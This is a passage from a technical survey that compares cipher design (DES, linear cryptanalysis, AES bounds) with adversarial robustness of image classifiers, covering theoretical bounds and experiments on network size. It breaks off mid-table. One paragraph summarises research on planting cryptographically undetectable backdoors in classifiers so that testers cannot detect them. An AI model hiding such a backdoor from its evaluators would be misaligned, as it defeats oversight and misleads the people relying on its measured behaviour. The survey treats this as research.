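With three rounds, using the relation in the first and last gives an equation that holds with probability p = 1/2 + 2 × (−20/64)², or about 0.70. With five rounds, the best equation has p = 0.519. The number of messages needed is proportional to 1/(p − 1/2)², so for five rounds, about 2,800 messages are enough to infer the XOR of the key bits correctly 97.7% of the time. With 16 rounds, p differs from 1/2 by about 1 in 11 million, and the attack needs about 2⁴⁷ messages.

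An improved version of linear cryptanalysis needs 2⁴³ messages with their encryptions. Matsui (1994), in *The First Experimental Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, ran it on twelve computers and recovered a full DES key in fifty days. Generating the messages and their encryptions took forty of those days. The attack requires about 18 times fewer messages than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker only has to know the messages rather than choose them.

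The DES design rules came close to preventing Matsui's attack. One rule required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a linear function of the input bits, but it did not cover combinations of output bits, and Matsui's strongest relation combines all four. Coppersmith writes that a rule covering every combination would have been more useful, but as far as he remembers, it was not among the criteria.

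Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed in a similar way. Its designers trained the network against a version of PGD adapted to the encoding, and it was 80% accurate under that attack. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of an ordinary PGD-trained network. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network could not adapt to a stronger attack because it had been trained only against the weaker one.

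The damage to DES was much smaller. According to *A Chosen-Plaintext Linear Attack on DES*, the most realistic attack after about 25 years was still to try every key, since all faster methods needed huge numbers of messages. Junod (2001), in *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack*, calls linear cryptanalysis the most powerful attack on DES at that time, but he counts only the computation needed once the 2⁴³ messages are available. His 21 simulated attacks usually needed less computation than Matsui had expected.

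DES therefore supports the principle of preparing for the strongest known attack, but it also shows that "strongest" depends on what the designers know. Its resistance to linear cryptanalysis came partly from the rule about single output bits and partly from its 16 rounds, which weaken any statistical pattern. PGD-trained networks have held up against later attacks more like DES than like thermometer encoding, since better attacks have lowered their accuracy by only a few points.

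### Provable bounds in AES

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen knew about differential and linear cryptanalysis when they designed the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001. They chose its structure so that they could prove limits on how effective each attack could be.

The argument again counts active S-boxes. AES has 128-bit blocks, and its S-box gives any particular output difference with a probability of at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶. The mixing steps between the S-boxes guarantee at least 25 active ones over any four rounds. A differential pattern over four rounds therefore has a probability of at most

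(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

There are only 2¹²⁸ different blocks, so an attacker cannot collect enough pairs. A similar calculation limits linear cryptanalysis. The correlation of a relation (twice the distance between its probability and 1/2) is at most 2⁻³ for each S-box, and so at most 2⁻⁷⁵ over four rounds. An attacker would need around 2¹⁵⁰ messages to detect a correlation that small. AES has at least ten rounds, which leaves a wide margin.

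These bounds apply to individual patterns, assume that the rounds are independent, and do not cover other kinds of attack. Certified training is more general in one way, because its bound covers every attack within the perturbation set. But it greatly reduces accuracy, whereas the bounds for AES do not make the cipher any less useful.

This difference exists partly because a cipher's designers have far more freedom. Coppersmith points out that DES would still decrypt correctly with any function in place of f, because decryption repeats the same XOR operations in reverse order. The designers could therefore choose f for its security and speed alone. A classifier's function must also give the right answers on real photographs, and nobody can specify that function in advance.

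### Attackers with limited computation

Kerckhoffs's first requirement was that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Modern cryptography makes this precise by limiting the attacker's computation. An attack runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. A cryptographic scheme is secure in this sense if every polynomial-time attack has only a negligible chance of success. With 56-bit keys, n² is 3,136, while the number of keys, 2ⁿ, is about 7 × 10¹⁶. With 128-bit keys, n² is still only 16,384, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. (DES has a fixed key length, so for DES itself cryptographers count the actual number of operations.)

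Mądry and colleagues compared their first-order adversary, which uses gradients, to the attacker in cryptography, whose running time is limited. They limited their adversary's methods instead because researchers did not yet have a good understanding of the computational complexity of many machine learning problems. They noted that nearly everyone in the field already solved optimisation problems with gradients. A network that resists all gradient-based attacks would then resist the attacks that people can currently carry out.

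Restricting an attacker to gradients limits the information it can use, but not how long it can compute. With enough random starting points, a first-order attacker could search the box of allowed perturbations almost exhaustively. A polynomial-time attacker has limited computing time but may use any information and any method. For example, the true gradient of thermometer encoding is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who used only that gradient would learn nothing, and the network would appear secure. BPDA breaks this defence with little computation by using the gradient of a different function. One could count BPDA as a first-order attack, but the class would then include attacks that use the gradient of any approximation, and resistance to PGD would be little evidence of resistance to the whole class.

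Attacks also take far more computation in cryptography than in adversarial training. A DES user performs one encryption, while an attacker who tries keys in turn needs 2⁵⁵ on average, about 36 million billion. Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. Attacking one image on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues takes 20 gradient steps, fewer than training uses on an image in three epochs. With 20 steps per image, the attack leaves the network wrong on more than half of the test images. Adversarial training has no setting that corresponds to key length, so the defender cannot make the attack infeasible with slightly more computation.

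Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack is faster than trying every key, even if nobody could carry out that attack. Every CIFAR-10 classifier is broken by that standard, and researchers instead compare classifiers by robust accuracy. Ciphers have almost no equivalent measure, because one recovered key exposes every message encrypted with it.

Adversarial training also uses attacks differently from cipher design. IBM's team studied differential cryptanalysis, turned it into design rules and then finalised the cipher. In adversarial training, the attack runs while the network is learning, so the network can adapt to that particular attack, as networks trained on FGSM did. Resistance to the training attack is therefore poor evidence of security, much as accuracy on the training images is poor evidence of accuracy on new ones. Athalye and colleagues similarly liken a final adaptive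 attack to an evaluation on test data.

### Formal results that connect the two fields

Some researchers have proved theorems instead of relying on an analogy with cryptography. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) limit the defender's computation instead of the attacker's. They construct a classification task for which a robust classifier exists and relatively few training examples contain enough information to find it. An efficient algorithm can learn the task with high clean accuracy, but no efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns only from statistical averages over the data can learn it robustly.

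In a simplified version, each input contains one faint value that gives the label directly and a long string that encodes the same label in a cipher. An ordinary learner uses the faint value and is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse that value with a small perturbation. The string survives such a perturbation, but the learner would have to break the cipher to use it. A follow-up paper with Lee, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), extends the result to all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption.

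On such a task, training could not find the right parameters in a reasonable time, even with a perfect attack and a network large enough to represent the robust classifier. The tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard for this reason.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) limit the attacker's computation, as cryptographers do. They construct a task and a classifier for which small adversarial perturbations exist, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. Mądry and colleagues had this kind of security in mind, but they limited the attacker to first-order methods rather than to a complexity class such as polynomial time. The construction relies on cryptographic information in the inputs, which ordinary photographs do not contain.

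The computational hardness that cryptography relies on can also work against the people who test a network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how a dishonest trainer could use cryptography to hide a backdoor in a classifier. The classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one under any efficient test, even though every input has an adversarial example that the trainer can compute with a secret key. Without the key, no feasible amount of attacking would reveal that the classifier's worst-case accuracy is lower than its measured accuracy under attack.

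## Why would a robust classifier need a more complex decision boundary?

Training against even a perfect attack cannot make a network robust if no choice of parameters would resist that attack. Mądry and colleagues point out that the lowest worst-case loss training can reach on a task depends on the network's architecture. They illustrate this with a set of points that a straight line can separate even though no straight line can separate the squares around them, and three points are enough to show the effect.

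### Three points and the squares around them

Suppose two red points lie at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and a blue point lies at (3, 1). The line x₁ − x₂ = 1 separates them, because x₁ − x₂ is 0 at both red points and 2 at the blue one. If a perturbation can change each coordinate by up to ε, each point can move anywhere within a square centered on it. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by ε increases x₁ − x₂ to 2ε for a red point, and the opposite change reduces it to 2 − 2ε for the blue point. The line therefore classifies every point in these squares correctly only if ε is below 0.5.

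No other line does better. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move the red points to (0.5, −0.5) and (4.5, 3.5), and the blue point to (2.5, 1.5), halfway between them. Any line that has both red points on one side also has the blue point on that side, because it lies between them.

The rule "blue if x₁ is above 1.5 and x₂ is below 2.5" does work at ε = 1:

| Point | x₁ under attack | x₂ under attack | Answer |
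|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), red | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Red, since x₁ is never above 1.5 |
| (4, 4), red | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | Red, since x₂ is never below 2.5 |
| (3, 1), blue | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | Blue, since both conditions always hold |

This rule works for every ε below 1.5. At 1.5 the blue square touches both red ones, so no classifier could be robust at a larger ε.

The boundary is now a corner instead of a line, and representing a corner takes a larger model. A line has three parameters (two weights and a threshold). A network with two ReLU units has nine, and it can represent a suitable corner by classifying a point as blue whenever ReLU(2 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 2) is below 0.5.

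At ε = 1, a line can classify at most two of the three points correctly under attack, and any line that gets two right under attack misclassifies the third even without an attack. Always answering "red" is one such solution. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks learned to assign every image the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

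### Counting the labellings a model can produce

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai et al., 2019) uses the VC dimension to compare ordinary and robust fitting. It considers classes of classifiers that can fit any labels on any n points in d dimensions, as long as every two points are more than 2δ apart. For ordinary fitting, a VC dimension of about n is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. If the classifier must also be correct throughout a ball of radius δ around each point, the VC dimension must be at least of order n·d.

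The factor d arises because two balls can together cover many points. Suppose we want to give the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) the labels +, − and +. We place one training point with label + at (1, −1, 1) and another with label − at (−1, 1, −1). The two are 2√3 apart, so the balls around them can have a radius of almost √3, or 1.73, without overlapping. Each of our three points is only √2, or 1.41, from the training point that shares its label. A classifier that is correct on balls of radius slightly larger than √2 must therefore label all three correctly. To get any other labelling, we move the two training points to other corners of the cube. In d dimensions, two training points fix d labels in this way, and n training points fix about n·d/2.

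The construction only works if the balls nearly touch. Their radius must be at least 82% of half the distance between the training points in three dimensions, and at least 99.98% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, extended the argument to smaller balls and found a much weaker requirement. If the radius is a fraction ρ of its maximum, the VC dimension must be at least of order n/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, n/(1 − ρ²) is only a third more than n.

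The number of parameters needed for a high VC dimension also depends on the network's depth. In networks of fixed depth, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a VC dimension of n·d takes about n·d parameters. In very deep networks, it can grow with the square of the number of parameters, so the same VC dimension can take only about √(n·d) parameters.

### Robust memorisation

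Kim and colleagues asked how many parameters a ReLU network needs to memorise a training set robustly. For any n labelled points in d dimensions, the network must be able to give the correct label throughout a ball around each point. The answer depends on the ratio ρ, which is the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. Only their ratio matters because rescaling the inputs and the first layer's weights changes both the radius and the distance without changing the number of parameters. The ratio must be below 1, since at 1 the balls around the closest two points with different labels touch.

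Ordinary memorisation takes about √n parameters. The paper shows that the following numbers are enough for robust memorisation, ignoring constants, logarithms and roughly d extra parameters for reading the input:

- √n if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) if ρ is larger but at most 1/(5√d), provided the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small part of each ball
- n · d² · ρ⁴ if ρ is larger than that

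The paper also proves that some training sets require at least

(ρ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + √n · min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)

parameters, again ignoring constants. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the formulas give these values:

| ρ | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6 million |
| Close to 1 | 11,000 | 100 million |

Because the constants are missing, only the growth from row to row is meaningful. When ρ is tiny, robustness requires no extra parameters. The number required then rises with ρ, but for large ρ the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of thousands, and nobody knows where the true number lies between them.

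Small balls don't add to what the network has to memorise. In the proof, the network first projects the points into a space with few dimensions. With m dimensions, this brings the points closer together by a factor of about √(m/d), but it doesn't shrink the balls. If ρ is small enough, the balls remain apart even in about log n dimensions. The network then divides this space into numbered cells and memorises a label for each occupied cell. Every ball fits inside one cell, so the whole ball gets the same label.

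Larger balls cross the borders between grid cells. The network can still handle them by processing the points in groups and shifting the grid for each group, but this takes more layers. Once ρ exceeds about 1/√d, projecting to so few dimensions would make the balls overlap, so the projection must keep about ρ²·d dimensions, which makes every layer wider.

Some of this width is unavoidable, as a simple training set shows. Let the origin be red, and let there be d blue points, each with a different coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If the first layer has m < d units, the input can move in at least d − m independent directions without changing the value of any unit. The squared distances of the blue points from the subspace spanned by these directions add up to at most m, so at least one blue point is within √(m/d) of that subspace. The balls have radius ρ/2, so an attacker who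 moves both this point and the origin can change the difference between them by up to ρ. If ρ is greater than √(m/d), the attacker can give the two inputs the same first-layer values, and the network must get one of them wrong. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²·d units.

The requirement is stricter for the ℓ∞ ball. For any ρ above 0.5, some training sets need a first layer with d units, or n − 1 if that is fewer. This is still easy to satisfy in practice. A convolutional layer that applies 16 filters at every position of a 32 × 32 image produces 16,384 values, while the image itself has 3,072.

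### The law of robustness

Other work measures robustness by how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. If L is small, small perturbations have little effect on the output.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on L for models with p parameters that fit n data points in d dimensions. The bound rests on three assumptions:

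- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise, with variance σ² that no function of the input can predict.

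If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by some margin τ, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. With about n parameters, a model can fit the noisy labels, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping the constant independent of d takes about n·d parameters.

The proof bounds how many functions a model must be able to represent to fit random labels. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1, and take one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, the function stays near its average, so it cannot often be close to +1 and also often be close to −1. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that the function matches it at a single point is at most about e^(−d/L²). The probability that the function fits all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²).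 A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, again up to logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the bound above.

About n·d parameters are also enough to fit n training points in d dimensions smoothly. A model can place a smooth bump at each training point, with the height of the point's label, and add the bumps together. This takes n·(d + 1) parameters, exactly the number of values in the training set. The model is therefore a stored copy of the data, and the theorem does not show that it would do well on new inputs.

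Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so n·d is 47 million, far more parameters than those networks needed. But the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If d is instead an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives a minimum of about 1 to 10 million parameters.

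This agreement is weak evidence. The law gives a minimum number of parameters, yet robust accuracy was already high at a fifth of the lowest predicted number. The law also concerns training error and Euclidean distance, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. The choice of effective dimension matters even more for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a value a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels and predicted that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest models had 0.1 to 1 billion. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which, multiplied by 14 million images, would give only 560 million parameters, within the range of the largest models at the time.

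The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so stopping training earlier can avoid it in practice. Compressing a large robust network into a small one avoids it only if the large network is exponentially large.

In later work, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any data in a bounded region. Their lower bound is of order √(n/p), without the factor d, so it no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters. The requirement of n·d parameters therefore depends on isoperimetry. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on each other, among other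 cases.

### Easy tasks with hard robust versions

A classifier has to be robust on new inputs, so memorising the training set is not enough. Some tasks are easy for a simple classifier but require a complex one under attack. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two constructed examples. In both, a robust classifier exists, and the difficulty does not come from a lack of data or computing time for training.

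In the first construction, every input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 values and the label +1, their sum is about 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum is almost always the correct label. But an attacker who changes each value by 0.03 can lower the sum by 3,000, to about −1,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is vulnerable on this task. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. The resulting classifier is almost perfectly robust, but it falls outside the simple class because rounding is not linear.

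The construction could also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A linear classifier that adds up more of the values is more accurate on clean inputs but easier to attack. This tradeoff exists only among linear classifiers, because the rounding classifier is both accurate and robust. A similar tradeoff in neural networks could mean that the networks are too simple, rather than that the task makes it impossible to be both accurate and robust.

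Rounding adds only a little computation, but a robust classifier for the second construction needs exponentially more. As in the cipher task from the previous section, each input has one faint value that gives the label directly and a string of n bits that also determines it. The difficulty in the cipher task was learning how to read the string, whereas here the label is such a complicated function of the bits that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can do noticeably better than guessing. A robust classifier has to compute this function once an attacker has erased the faint value. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature.

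Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved a related result for data with well-separated classes. They place points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions and give each grid point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other, so a flat boundary separates the classes. But an attacker can push the last coordinate across 1/2, and neighbouring grid points may have different labels, so a robust classifier must encode the label of each grid point. With five grid positions per dimension and d = 10, there are 5⁹ labels, or about two million.

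For some choice of labels, any ReLU network whose size is less than exponential in d has a robust error above a fixed constant. This holds even for very small perturbations, since the last coordinate can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. Robustness on the training set alone takes far fewer parameters. Li and colleagues showed that about n·d nonzero ones are enough if ρ is below 0.5. They conjecture that this difference explains why adversarially trained networks do so much better under attack on training images than on test images.

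If the data lie on a k-dimensional curved surface inside the larger space, the required size is exponential in k instead of d. This is a large improvement for MNIST, where k may be around 10. But the theorem still describes the worst possible arrangement of classes on such a surface. Photographs of frogs and trucks don't alternate at random from one grid point to the next, and we can't tell from the theorem how close they come to that worst case.

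### How far apart image classes are

Some researchers had suggested that robustness and accuracy conflict because the classes lie very close together or overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest image of a different class. The table shows the smallest such distance in each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives ρ, the ratio of ε to half that distance.

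| Dataset | Smallest distance | ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, at the more usual ε | 0.737 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images. Every ratio is below 1, so the boxes around images of different classes never overlap. Test images were also far from training images of other classes, at least 0.220 away on CIFAR-10.

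Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated. The classifier measures an input's distance to each class and assigns the input to the nearest one. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a perturbation of less than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task.

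However, using this rule requires knowing every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which can fail on a new image that is far from all of them. It would also have to store about 154 million values for CIFAR-10, which is again n·d. Yang and colleagues built example networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but left open how to train such networks with existing methods. Li and colleagues object that the rule may be too complex for a network of reasonable size to approximate. Their grid is also well separated, and the rule is too complex in that case.

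The measured ratios also show that the memorisation bounds leave the number of parameters needed for real images largely undetermined. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues' proof that robustness needs no extra parameters applies only when ρ is below about 1 in 14 million. The ratio at the usual ε is about 0.29, where the number of parameters proven sufficient is much larger than the number proven necessary. This comparison is rough because the threshold of 1 in 14 million is for Euclidean balls. Both bounds also assume that the network must be able to fit any labels, including random ones, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label.

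### Whether training finds the robust boundary

Training may fail to find a robust boundary even when the network is large enough to represent it. For very wide networks, however, Gao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training brings the loss under the training attack to within any chosen distance of the best achievable worst-case loss. The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so it is more useful when that attack is stronger. The required widths are also unrealistic. In the theorem for deep networks, halving the allowed distance multiplies the required width by 128.

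Adversarial training can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows this on artificial data in which some input values separate two classes by a simple rule and others by a more complicated one. Under small perturbations, adversarially trained networks used only the simple values. When the perturbations were large enough that a robust classifier had to use both kinds, training collapsed and the networks were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the preference for simple features, at least in ordinary training. A network that minimises its training error fits simple features first and may ignore complex ones that are more robust.

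In other cases, the training data do not contain enough information to learn a robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on any of these tasks, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family. A larger network would therefore not help.

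## Do larger networks become more robust in experiments?

The theorems give only a wide range for the number of parameters a robust classifier of real images needs. To measure the effect of size directly, researchers have trained networks of different sizes against the same attack.

### Doubling a small network on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues started with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. A filter is a small grid of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image. They doubled all three numbers four times, up to 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, the size of the MNIST network in their main results. At each size they trained one network on clean images, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3.

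The original MNIST results appear only as curves, without printed values. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the same series of networks again in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, and their figures show the same pattern. Each doubling in the series roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

| Scale | Parameters | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD, PGD training |
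|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 98.25% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 98.72% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 4 | 200,000 | 99.07% | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| 8 | 800,000 | 99.20% | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| 16 | 3.2 million | 99.31% | 99.02% | 94.65% |

Ordinary training works at every network size, but PGD training fails completely at the two smallest and first succeeds at scale 4. Another sixteenfold increase in parameters adds only 3.3 percentage points of robust accuracy and 0.9 points of clean accuracy.

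The 11.35% figure is the share of ones among the test digits (1,135 of 10,000), so the failed networks are evidently answering "1" every time, as in the collapse that Mądry and colleagues reported. A constant answer is useless for classification, but no attack can change it, and adversarial training minimises the loss under attack. A network that always gives each digit a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image.

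Suppose another network resists the attack on 40% of the images, with a loss near zero. On the remaining 60%, the attack reduces the probability of the correct digit to 1%, for a loss of 4.6. The average is 2.76, so the constant answer has the lower training loss, even if the other network classifies almost every clean image correctly.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of capacity, which forces training to give up clean accuracy to gain any robustness. Ye and colleagues describe it as an optimisation problem in which training usually gets stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some directions. The two explanations differ on whether a small robust network exists, which pruning experiments can test.

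### A ten times wider network on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used the same narrow and wide networks as in their FGSM comparison. Both are ResNets, a standard type of image network. These are the results after PGD training at ε = 8/255:

| Test | Narrow | Wide | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.4% | 87.3% | 7.9 |
| FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% | 4.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 47.1% | 50.0% | 2.9 |
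| PGD, 20 steps | 43.7% | 45.8% | 2.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | 57.7% | 64.2% | 6.5 |

The extra width mostly improved clean accuracy, and the gain shrank as the direct attack became stronger. Of the images that the narrow network classified correctly without an attack, about 55% were still classified correctly after 20 steps of PGD, compared with about 52% for the wide network. The extra width therefore let the network classify more clean images correctly, but did not make those classifications more robust.

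The last row needs a similar correction. Mądry and colleagues concluded that attacks transfer less well between larger networks, and the wide network did resist more of the transferred perturbations. But among the clean images each network classified correctly, the share that stayed correct under these perturbations rose only from 73% to 74%.

The training loss changed far more, with the average cross-entropy on perturbed training images falling from 1.11 for the narrow network to 0.0218 for the wide one. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of these images. The same kind of attack caused errors on 50% of test images.

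The wide network therefore had enough capacity to fit its training set under attack, and its main weakness was on new images. This agrees with Li and colleagues' theorem that robustness on training images can require far fewer parameters than robustness on new ones. It also means that a falling training loss, which Mądry and colleagues present as evidence for capacity, is a poor predictor of how much robustness a larger network will gain on test images.

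Seeing whether the improvement is steady takes more than two widths. Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at five widths, from one sixteenth of the usual width to the full width. Accuracy under PGD rose with each increase in width, from 34.4% to 49.3% overall, but more than half of that gain came from the first doubling, from one sixteenth to one eighth. Clean accuracy again rose more than accuracy under attack, from 57.2% to 82.7%.

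### Width, depth and regularisation

Gowal and colleagues varied width and depth separately. Their smallest CIFAR-10 network had 28 layers, a width multiplier of 10 and 36 million parameters. The largest in this comparison had about seven times as many parameters. The table shows robust accuracy under their combined attacks for networks trained without extra images.

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
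|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

Larger networks were more robust, but the gain was small for a sevenfold increase in parameters. From the smallest network to the largest, robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by about the same amount, from 84.9% to 87.2%. With 500,000 extra training images, the same increase in size raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points, from 58.4% to 61.1%, and clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

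For a similar number of parameters, added depth improved robustness slightly more than added width. The network with 46 layers and width 15 has nearly as many parameters as the one with 28 layers and width 20, and takes about as long to train. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust without the extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them. Smaller differences in the table may be noise, because for each size except the smallest, the group trained only two networks and kept the one that did better on validation images.

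Comparisons like this one also depend on regularisation, the penalties that training adds to the loss. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined the penalty on differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. When the penalty's strength was fixed, wider networks had better clean accuracy but were less stable under perturbation, which could cancel or even reverse the benefit. The paper's remedy is to strengthen the penalty as the network gets wider.

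The drop from 55% to 52% in Mądry and colleagues' experiment fits this finding, although their method has no such penalty. However, stability does not always decline as networks grow. Among Gowal and colleagues' networks, about 60% of correctly classified images survived the attack on the smallest and 61% on the largest.

Gowal and colleagues also tested changes to weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. When they removed it from the smallest network, robust accuracy fell from 50.8% to 45.7%, a drop about twice as large as the gain from using seven times as many parameters. With ten times the usual weight decay, robust accuracy fell to 47.6%. If a larger network needs a different setting, a comparison that keeps the old one can easily hide the effect of size.

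Robustness also depends on where a network's parameters are. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues improved robustness by reducing the capacity of the last stage, the final group of layers. Total parameter count therefore cannot predict which of two networks will be more robust. This result contradicts the rule that larger networks are more robust, but not the claim that some minimum capacity is necessary.

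### Very deep networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019) make the strongest claim for depth in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained on ImageNet with 30 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 and tested with 2,000 steps. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for an attacker than causing any error.

Ordinary image classification improves only marginally when a network grows beyond about 152 layers. Under adversarial training, Xie and Yuille found substantial and consistent gains in robustness up to 638 layers. They argue that adversarial images form a more complex distribution than clean ones, so a network deep enough for ordinary classification is still too shallow for adversarial training.

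Results in the same paper also suggest that size does not explain every failure. A 152-layer network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images reached 20.9% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, while a network of the same depth trained only on adversarial images reached 39.2%.

Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalisation. Clean and adversarial images produce different batch averages, and a mixed batch combines them. When they kept separate averages for each kind of image, the network reached 38.3% while still training on both. Making batch normalisation work the same way in training and testing added another 3 points to the network trained only on adversarial images.

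Mixing clean images with adversarial ones in training may also have contributed to Kurakin and colleagues' failure on ImageNet in 2016, which they suggested larger models could remedy. Xie and Yuille nearly doubled robust accuracy on ImageNet by removing the clean images, without adding any layers.

### Is size needed to represent a robust function or to find it?

No training method will help small networks if they fail because they cannot represent a robust function. But if they can represent one and training cannot find it, it should be possible to get a robust small network by training a large one and then shrinking it. Ye and colleagues tested this with pruning, which removes parts of a network.

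Their method prunes during adversarial training. It keeps a second copy of the weights in which only the filters with the largest weights are nonzero. Each round has two steps:

1. Train the network on PGD examples, with an extra penalty that pulls its weights towards the copy.
2. Update the copy from the new weights, again keeping only the strongest filters.

The two sets of weights gradually converge, and the unused filters can then be deleted. The resulting network has the same architecture as a small network that could be trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy under PGD for small networks pruned this way, small networks trained from scratch, and the full-width network. Each pruned result is the best among the larger starting networks. LeNet is a small convolutional network.

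| Dataset and network | Share of full width | Trained from scratch | Pruned | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
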